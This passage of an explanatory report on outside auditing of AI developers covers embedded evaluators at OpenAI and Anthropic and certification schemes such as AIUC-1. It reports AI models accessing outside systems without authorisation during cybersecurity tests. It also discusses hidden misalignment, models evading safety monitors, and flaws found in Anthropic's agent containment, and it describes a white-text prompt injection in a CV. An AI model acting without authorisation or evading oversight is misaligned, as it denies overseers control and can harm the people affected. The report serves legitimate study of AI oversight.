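| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Subversion in training, tests and internal use; six people for four months | OpenAI can have confidential material redacted; special rule for what staff tell Apollo |
| OpenAI, METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
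| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Same, and no results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR's report on Anthropic's research came out a week after the team's eleven weeks ended, so redaction doesn't have to take long.

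Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff are to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and to read raw chains of thought, selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce acknowledges that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

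The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit because the public knows least about those models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an unreleased model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. The public would have to wait until the model's release to learn of the problem, and might never learn of it if OpenAI used the model only internally.

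Apollo cannot freely publish what it learns in conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to embarrass it.

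NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with any OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who knows nothing about a system will not think to ask for its records, and Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

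OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, because METR's access is deep but covers only one part of the company. METR can sample saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and set its own priorities within that run.

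Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less to rely on.

METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it, since METR's work covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's pilots give outside testers more access than most have had, but each covers too little of the company to support a conclusion about the whole.

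### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company had completed in August. In that section, Anthropic argues that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. It bases this on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It also claims that if they did have such misalignment, safeguards such as monitoring would be "somewhat likely" to reduce the harm. Anthropic lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

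The reviewers had much less access than METR's resident team. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new terms, so the company could still veto publication or redact any part. It did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, and those changes did not alter any conclusions.

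The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

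METR's reason for agreeing matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model can covertly cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that a model with that ability has a dangerous hidden aim, and a 20% chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is the product of the three, or 0.04%. If the next model has a 50% chance of having that ability, the risk rises to 1%, 25 times higher, even though its training and the safeguards are no worse. The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model should also be better at evading the safeguards. METR's agreement therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and provides little reassurance about their successors.

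The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. The reviewers could report that the omitted examples made the monitoring look weaker, but readers still do not know how much weaker it is.

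This is strong evidence that evaluators should see the unpublished versions of a company's documents. It is weaker evidence about how safe Anthropic is, because the reviewers did not test the monitoring or interview the people who run it. They had to rely on Anthropic's account, including its choice of examples.

### Faults that the companies had missed

Outsiders have also found weaknesses by testing a company's defences directly. In one exercise listed on METR's website, a single METR staff member spent only three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor and contain AI agents inside Anthropic, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Querying the public model could not have revealed them.

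Outside experts can sometimes find the flaws in a company's safety report just by reading it carefully. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and judged the report's evidence inadequate for its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the model's record since release supported it, so a simple pass or fail would have left out one of its two judgements.

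In another case, the company found the fault itself while preparing material for an outsider. By July 2026 Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four known cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

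METR did not discover that incident, but it might have stayed hidden without METR's request. The case also shows a limit of access, because the company was willing to share its records but did not know that its search had missed some relevant ones. An evaluator who receives "all the transcripts" should find out how the company knows that none are missing.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. The model's usual safeguards were off. If the true rate was nine in 43, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The institute's own set-up contributed to the harm, which shows that deeper access also lets outside testers cause accidents. The institute had deliberately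 left the model connected to the internet, which it no longer does as standard.

### Secrecy and security

Companies have good reasons to keep some things from the public. Anthropic points out that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about training and computing power is commercially sensitive. A description of how a company's monitors work would help anyone trying to evade them.

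Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can see a company's secrets without publishing them, as accountants routinely do. A few members of the audit team can examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public gets a summary, and the board and sometimes a regulator get the full report.

This works only if the public version discloses its omissions. METR's right to state that Anthropic removed important evidence is therefore very valuable. Without it, readers could not tell a well-supported conclusion from one whose support they cannot see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right at OpenAI as an essential part of the agreement. A second evaluator with the same access could also check the first one's work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise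 and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

An evaluator might also leak or lose confidential material. Each extra person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another person to bribe or hack. The usual safeguard is to have evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI. Six visitors add little risk at a company where many employees already have such access, provided the company vets the visitors as carefully as its employees. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse that power to keep out a critic, so evaluators should publish any refusal and the reason for it.

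### Cost

METR spent about 27 person-weeks over its eleven weeks at Anthropic, or a little over half a year of one person's work. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years if they work full time. These are small amounts of work for a frontier developer, although they leave out the time its own staff spend answering questions and collecting records.

Evaluators who know what to look for are the scarcer resource. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and if every frontier company wanted a team of six, there might not be enough good evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose growing the supply of auditors, automating more of the work and reserving the deeper audits for the most advanced developers. A start-up that sells a billing agent does not need METR on site, because its customers would learn more from a few thousand well-designed test conversations.

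### Evaluators who grow close to their hosts

Gyges (2026) raises another objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

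METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In the two months after Gyges wrote, METR called one of Anthropic's central safety arguments far from adequate and suggested that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. An organisation that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have written either. But friendly evaluators may also go easy on a company by not pursuing a suspicion, which would not show up in their published work. It would help to rotate staff, require a gap before an evaluator can take a job with the host company, and add a second team whose members have no friends there.

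Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. Anthropic offered METR its access voluntarily and could withdraw it, and only a law could change that. A gradual withdrawal would be harder to notice than a sudden one, for example if the company answered requests more slowly or moved sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot read. Evaluators could guard against this by regularly publishing what they asked for, what they received and how long it took.

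## Who is qualified to audit an AI system

An evaluator working on-site at Anthropic can still miss a fault if nobody on the team would recognise it. There is no single profession of AI auditor. Auditing even a fairly ordinary product can require five kinds of skill, and very few people have all of them.

### Five skills in one audit

Suppose an employer uses a program that ranks job applicants based on their CVs, and an auditor has to report whether it treats men and women alike.

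Someone who knows how to test models would run the program on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name. They would also submit the same CV several times, because a language model may score it differently each time. A two-point gap between James and Emily means little if James's score varies by five points from one run to the next.

A security specialist would treat the CV itself as a possible attack. An applicant can add a line of white text, which a human reader will not see but the program will process, with an instruction to rank that applicant first. This is called prompt injection, and if it works, the ranking is unreliable for every applicant.

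A recruitment specialist would know that a gap in employment often means parental leave, so a hiring program that marks down gaps will mark down many mothers. The specialist would also ask whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job. Other uses of AI require other specialists. A model tester can count how many laboratory questions a model answers, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the answers omit the step where beginners usually fail.

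A statistician would check whether the numbers support the conclusion. Suppose a hiring program shortlists 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that US regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. But a program that ignored sex and shortlisted 17 of the 40 applicants would produce a gap at least this large, in favor of either sex, about half the time. If these same two rates came from 2,000 men and 2,000 women, chance would not plausibly explain the gap.

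The auditor's particular skill is handling evidence. A trained auditor picks the CVs to examine instead of accepting a folder prepared by the vendor. They compare the program's log with the employer's records, and if 12,000 people applied but the log lists 11,200, they find out what happened to the other 800. They write down each step so someone else could repeat it, and they refuse to give an opinion that the evidence does not support.

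### What accountants and engineers miss

Accountants are good at this last skill, and their professional bodies, whose members would be paid for AI work, argue that it qualifies them to do that work. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* says that certified public accountants (CPAs) have the "credibility and skill sets" to deal with AI's trust problem. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), which announces a joint paper with the AICPA, calls accountants "uniquely positioned" to help.

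Suppose the vendor of the CV program keeps a signed record of a bias test before every release. An accountant can confirm that the records are genuine, that the dates match the releases and that every release has a test. But the records could look perfect even if the test used CVs with the names removed, while the live program reads names. An accountant who has never tested a model could easily miss that difference.

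An engineer would probably spot the missing names within minutes, but might make other mistakes. Engineers who attack models tend to follow whatever looks promising, which helps them find faults but not estimate how common those faults are. If an engineer tries 300 clever prompts and 12 succeed, the 4% success rate is very weak evidence about ordinary use. The engineer may also take the vendor's word that the test version is the one customers use. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when its search for security incidents missed a set of transcripts containing one. Financial auditors routinely check that a set of records is complete.

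The obvious solution is a team that combines domain and technical expertise. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an audit of radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reviewing every case where the AI had failed. The radiologist can tell whether a missed shadow mattered to the patient, and the data scientist can look for what the missed cases have in common.

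A team can still fail if its members work separately. The model tester may assume the accountant has checked the version number, while the accountant assumes this is a technical matter. One person has to be responsible for the audit opinion. The specialists also need the right to record a disagreement, because a leader who knows only accounting could overrule the one member who noticed the problem.

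### Audits with no defined auditor

Research on AI audits seldom specifies who should do them. Davis and her colleagues screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that met their criteria, all about audits that look beyond a model to how it works with other components, people or systems. Only 26 of the 58 documents (44.8%) used the word "auditor", and most of those did not state the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.

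About two-thirds of the documents described joint audits, often without making clear who led the work or was responsible for the result. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, roughly as often as specialists in the field where the system was used.

Fewer than 5% of the documents, at most two, referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and her colleagues counted more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities that the audits were supposed to assess. One study was presented as an audit of AI systems for diagnosing skin cancer but measured only the model, so it could not show how the whole system would perform in a clinic. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors must complete specified training in the industry's quality standard before they may certify anyone.

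These figures describe the research literature better than the auditing market. The researchers searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and left out standards from ISO and the engineers' body IEEE. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed or described an approach without applying an existing one, and there is less need to name an auditor in a proposal than in a finished audit. The review is good evidence that researchers have not agreed on who an AI auditor is, but it cannot show how competent commercial auditors are.

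### The ISO chain

The standards the review left out are more explicit. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's main AI standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI. It covers matters such as risk, data quality, security and how the organisation checks its algorithms.

A buyer can infer from this certificate that the CV program's vendor has processes for managing risks such as bias and that an outsider has checked whether the vendor follows them. The certificate does not state how biased the program is or set a limit on bias. ISO has separate standards for certifying products, and a product certifier can take the management-system certificate into account to avoid repeating work. A buyer who wants assurance about the program itself should ask for a product certificate or for test results.

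A buyer's trust in a vendor's certificate depends on a chain of organisations. If the certifier is Schellman, its auditors examine the vendor's processes, and someone who did not take part in the audit reviews their report and decides whether to issue the certificate. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has examined Schellman and found it competent to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation bodies in other countries review ANAB. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

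In July 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the certifiers. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025. Both came before the new standard, so ANAB presumably relied on the general rules for certifiers of management systems and any requirements of its own. In *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), BSI, which sells copies of it, says the standard sets specific competence criteria because the market is new.

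The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) prepared that January, has the certifier define what its staff must know in six areas:

- management systems for AI in general
- the relevant standards and certification schemes
- the law on AI
- AI's terminology, methods and tools
- the client's line of business
- the client's products, processes and organisation

The requirements apply to the auditors and to the people who read the report and decide on the certificate. Most also apply to whoever picks the audit team. A certifier must also match the team to the technology and its use. Auditors who know fraud detection would not automatically be suitable for a company that makes image recognition software for hospitals. Under the draft, the certifier can assemble a group with the necessary skills, since one person may not have them all.

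It also has strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not sell its clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name. Its staff may teach public courses using generic material, and during an audit they may point out possible improvements as long as they do not recommend a specific solution. The certifier must also have insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This covers failures in the certification work, not product liability, so it would not necessarily help an applicant whom the CV program treated unfairly.

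The main weakness is that each certifier decides how much its auditors need to know. One might require every team to include someone who has built and tested models, while another might accept a week's course. ANAB can object if the requirements are too low, and its assessors can watch an audit team at work, but they are still judging the certifier's procedures. Accreditation does not appear to depend on how many known faults the auditors can find.

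Relying on accreditation may be reasonable for a management-system certificate. The auditor checks whether a company follows certain processes, and accreditation bodies have long experience of judging that kind of work. The problem is when a buyer assumes that accreditation also shows the auditor can test a model.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, does involve testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. The certificate has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, safety, reliability and privacy. The table compares it with the two certificates or reports that buyers are most likely to see alongside it.

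| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC committee | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who runs technical tests on the agent | Nobody has to | Nobody has to | AIUC |
| Who gathers the other evidence | Certifier | Licensed accountant | Audit firm, such as Schellman |
| Who issues the result | Certifier | Licensed accountant | AIUC |
| Who vouches for the auditor | Accreditation body, such as ANAB | State licence and peer review | AIUC |
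| How often | Yearly check, renewal every three years | Usually every year | Yearly audit, tests every quarter |

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it had become the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1. The headline uses the word "accredited", but the ANAB accreditation mentioned in the announcement is for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC is the only organisation that vouches for Schellman as an AIUC-1 auditor.

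Under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which agent to submit. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also has a say in what counts as one, including which tools and data belong to it. A company could certify a simple help-desk agent and leave out the one that issues refunds.

In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers one tool, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG staff by voice to collect what they know. A KPMG spokesperson told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not provide immunity from risk.

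### The case for AIUC-1

The best argument for AIUC-1 is that certification includes adversarial testing of the agent. According to Schellman, this involves thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. KPMG reports that its tool went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as invented facts and prompt injection, though the two companies may be counting different things. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires such tests.

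Even so, a system could pass all 900 tests and still fail occasionally. If all the tests were for the same kind of failure and AIUC found none, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If AIUC divided the tests equally among nine kinds of failure, each kind would get 100 tests, and its limit would be about 3%.

Quarterly testing is better than annual testing because a vendor may change the model behind its agent several times between annual audits. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. The updates help the standard keep up with new attacks, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements.

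The division of work also makes sense, because it partly combines the engineer's skills with the accountant's. AIUC, whose founders include people from Anthropic, tests the agent, and an audit firm collects the documents and writes the report. It is less clear who supplies knowledge of the field where the agent is used. Schellman names a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders behind the standard, but security leaders are not the right people to judge whether an agent gives sound advice about medicines.

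### The case against

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser concludes that AIUC-1 is a "standard" only on AIUC's own authority, since no outside accreditation body backs it. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step and compares it with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

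AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to certify honestly, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. But suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a weak agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $20,000, so AIUC would still profit from certifying it. If the chance were 10%, the expected claim would be $100,000, and AIUC would expect to lose money. So the insurance gives AIUC a reason to refuse weak agents only where failures are common and traceable enough to produce claims.

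Zeltser warns that a vendor may be able to meet some of the certificate's safety and society requirements with documents alone, because those requirements involve judgement. A buyer should ask which requirements AIUC tested and which an auditor checked only by reviewing documents.

Most of what a buyer can read about AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell it or have bought it. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) appears on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, and Sigman wrote it for Schellman. Sensiba advertises its own provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a claim by Fieldguide, which sells AI agents for audit work, that it is the first platform in its category to earn the certificate. This doesn't make the facts wrong, but nobody in this group has much reason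 to publicise an agent that passed and then failed in use.

### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

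A SOC 2 report can show whether the vendor controls access to its systems and manages changes to them, but not whether a stranger can talk the agent into revealing a customer's records. AIUC's tests check for that, but they depend on the controls that SOC 2 covers, because a test result is of little use if engineers can change the agent the next day without telling anyone.

The pairing also lends AIUC-1 some of the AICPA's authority, which buyers have reason to be cautious about. Licensed accountants answer to state boards and take part in peer review, so other accountants may examine their share of the work. But a peer reviewer from another accounting firm probably can't judge whether AIUC's attacks on the agent were any good. Unless the full launch adds an outside check on those tests, buyers will still have to rely on AIUC's own authority for them.

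Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the AICPA is also consulting on new SOC 2 criteria until mid-January. KPMG, which sells SOC examinations, expects the new criteria to address AI, and lists the competence of the audit team among the AI issues that accountants need to consider. Even with new criteria, firms will still need people who understand the systems they examine.

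### Licences, accreditation and measured results

An individual earns a CPA licence by passing an examination and gaining experience, and a state board can later revoke it. Anyone who signs a fraudulent report therefore risks their career, which is a real deterrent. But the examination covers accounting, and there is no comparable compulsory licence for people who test AI models. Such a licence would also go out of date sooner than a CPA's. An accountant who qualified in 2016 still knows most of what matters about a balance sheet, while a model tester who stopped learning in 2023 has never worked with agents like today's. A licence also cannot be the only safeguard, since the allegations about Delve concern reports that need a licensed accountant's signature.

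Accreditation belongs to a firm, which suits work that needs a team. An accreditation body can examine how the firm chooses auditors, handles conflicts of interest and reviews reports, none of which a personal licence covers. But the firm keeps its accreditation when people leave. If the only employee who can test models resigns, the accreditation may look the same until the next assessment.

An auditor's measured performance comes closest to what a buyer wants to know. Financial auditing measures this in part. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audits of US public companies, and Journal of Accountancy reports that its 2025 inspections found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 where a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors assess the quality of the work, but they usually have no list of the actual errors in the accounts to check it against.

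Planting flaws in an AI system gives examiners a known list against which to check an auditor's findings. If auditors had to find at least 14 of 20 planted flaws to qualify, one who typically finds 80% of such flaws would pass about 91% of the time, and one who finds half would pass about 6% of the time. The examination might take a few weeks and would distinguish between these auditors fairly well.

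An overall pass mark on a planted-flaw test can hide a missing skill. If the 20 faults consist of five each in model behaviour, security, statistics and medical content, a team with no medical knowledge could miss all five medical faults and still pass by finding the other 15. The examiner should therefore set a minimum score for each skill and publish the scores separately. Even with only five faults of each kind, a score of zero would be a clear warning. The test also measures only the ability to find faults, so an auditor who finds every planted fault may still keep quiet about real ones when a client is paying.

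The evidence that an auditor is competent should match the claim being audited. For a claim about procedures, an accredited firm with experienced auditors is probably enough. For a claim about what a model does, a buyer should also ask how often the team finds faults of that kind when they have been planted deliberately, and who planted them. A named, licensed auditor is most useful when the main risk is that someone will sign off on work nobody did.

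These kinds of proof can be combined without waiting for a new profession. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to define what their auditors must know, and a certifier could add a planted-fault test to its own requirements. AIUC could test 20 agents prepared by a rival, some sound and some faulty, and publish its detection and false alarm rates. These rates would give buyers better evidence than AIUC's own authority.

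## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor must be able to find faults and willing to report them. But the company that a bad report would hurt usually chooses the auditor, negotiates what the audit will cover and decides whether to hire the auditor again.

### How a client can bend an audit

Suppose the vendor of the hospital billing agent needs an audit before a hospital will sign. The vendor talks to three firms and hires the one that asks for the least access. It excludes telephone calls from the audit because it suspects the agent handles them badly. It offers its own test conversations, which save the auditor a month of work but include only attacks the agent already resists. When the auditor writes in the draft report that the agent "revealed patients' records", the vendor asks to change this to "disclosed limited information under adversarial conditions". The auditor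 may find each request reasonable, and it could lose next year's contract by refusing any of them.

An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still worry that the client will not renew the contract. If the audit brings in $200,000 a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years, a damning first report puts $800,000 of later fees at risk. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that this limit may be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are few clients. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and charged each the same fee, would get about 17% of its income from each.

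Evaluators who take no fee, such as Transluce at OpenAI, still depend on the developer for future access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, do no other significant business with them and offer no reward that depends on the findings. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

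The forum also has a standard for evaluations, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises it for leaving gaps. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 state whether they work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they used to or hope to. METR could truthfully answer "No" even though one member of its team at Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

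AEF-1 also lets a developer's competitor own part of the evaluator if the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know about the investment.

### What happened to bond ratings

US rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds during the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that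 who pays an agency affects its ratings, because S&P was rating the same kind of bond before and after the change.

The consequences were much worse in the market for mortgage securities. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. One cause was that issuers paid for the ratings, so a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could take its business to another. The agencies also relied on poor models, and house prices fell across the country.

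### Other ways to choose and pay

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Where the money comes from | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery among approved firms | The developer, at a fixed fee | The winner may lack the right skills |
| Common fund | The fund's managers | A levy on all developers | Developers may try to control the fund |
| Appointment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or taxpayers | The regulator needs expertise and may face political pressure |
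| Mandatory rotation | The developer, which must change firms every few years | The developer | Each new auditor has to learn the company from scratch |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The developer's premiums | The insurer cannot lose more than its own capital |

Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. In the earlier example, with two careful auditors and one careless one, about 17% of certified systems were unsafe when developers could shop. If a lottery gave each developer one auditor and no second attempt, the share would fall to about 8%. The careless auditor would still account for most of the unsafe systems that passed, so a lottery works best when someone also removes bad auditors from the list. The lottery should also draw from a separate list for each skill, or a biosecurity audit might go to a firm with no biosecurity expertise.

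A common fund need not be expensive. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, enough to employ 250 people at $400,000 each. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people now specialise in evaluating frontier AI. The fund would also have to check auditors' work, as the Gujarat researchers did with back-checks, because an auditor with a guaranteed flat fee can increase its profit by doing less.

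If a regulator appoints the auditor, the developer has no say in the choice, which is an advantage only if the regulator wants an honest audit. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could appoint lenient auditors, and a hostile one could appoint auditors who fail every developer. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving a list of firms and choosing among them by lottery.

Mandatory rotation gives an auditor less to gain from keeping a client happy. The European Union generally makes listed companies and banks change audit firms after ten years, while US law requires only the partner in charge to change, after five years. A firm in its final year has no future audit fees to lose from that client. But the client still chooses the next firm, and may not hire one with a reputation for toughness. Frontier AI also has so few qualified evaluators that, under rotation, developers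 might soon run out of new ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends none of these models, because there is little evidence of how well they work. In January 2026 it called for progress towards an alternative by the end of the year. The White House accord, signed eight months later, apparently still lets developers choose their own auditors.

### The case for insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that whoever checks a developer should lose money when the check is wrong. Gabriel Weil is a law professor and a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, the think tank that published the essay. Weil wants the law to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. Insurers would then judge how safe each developer is, using their own specialists or outside evaluators.

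An insurer loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low and loses the client if it sets the premium too high. Suppose a developer's agents have a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the right premium is $500,000 a year. A security measure that halves the risk would save the developer $250,000 a year in premiums, which gives the developer a reason to adopt the measure and show the insurer that it works.

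The insurer also stands to lose money after the first assessment, which gives it a reason to keep monitoring, and it can demand repairs as a condition of cover. Under Weil's proposal, a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires it to judge whether a model is safe.

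Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed to know which electrical products were dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they insist on a safe one. By contrast, a company that suffers a cyberattack by a rogue AI model may never have bought anything from the model's developer.

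Insurers may also invest in safety measures that no single client would pay for. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects its neighbours. A company that insures the whole street benefits from the neighbours' safety, but the owner of the house gains nothing from it.

### Losses too large or too uncertain to price

The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion of capital. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than its capital, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A premium based on that loss would reflect 1% of the expected damage.

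Weil accepts this, writing that for such risks insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". The essay therefore adds a requirement that insurers disclose their risk assessments, with liability for false ones. Developers could also share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused, as US nuclear operators do, and courts could award heavy damages after a near miss. The government could cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. The terrorism programme caps payouts at $100 billion a year, far below the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States by an estimate Weil cites.

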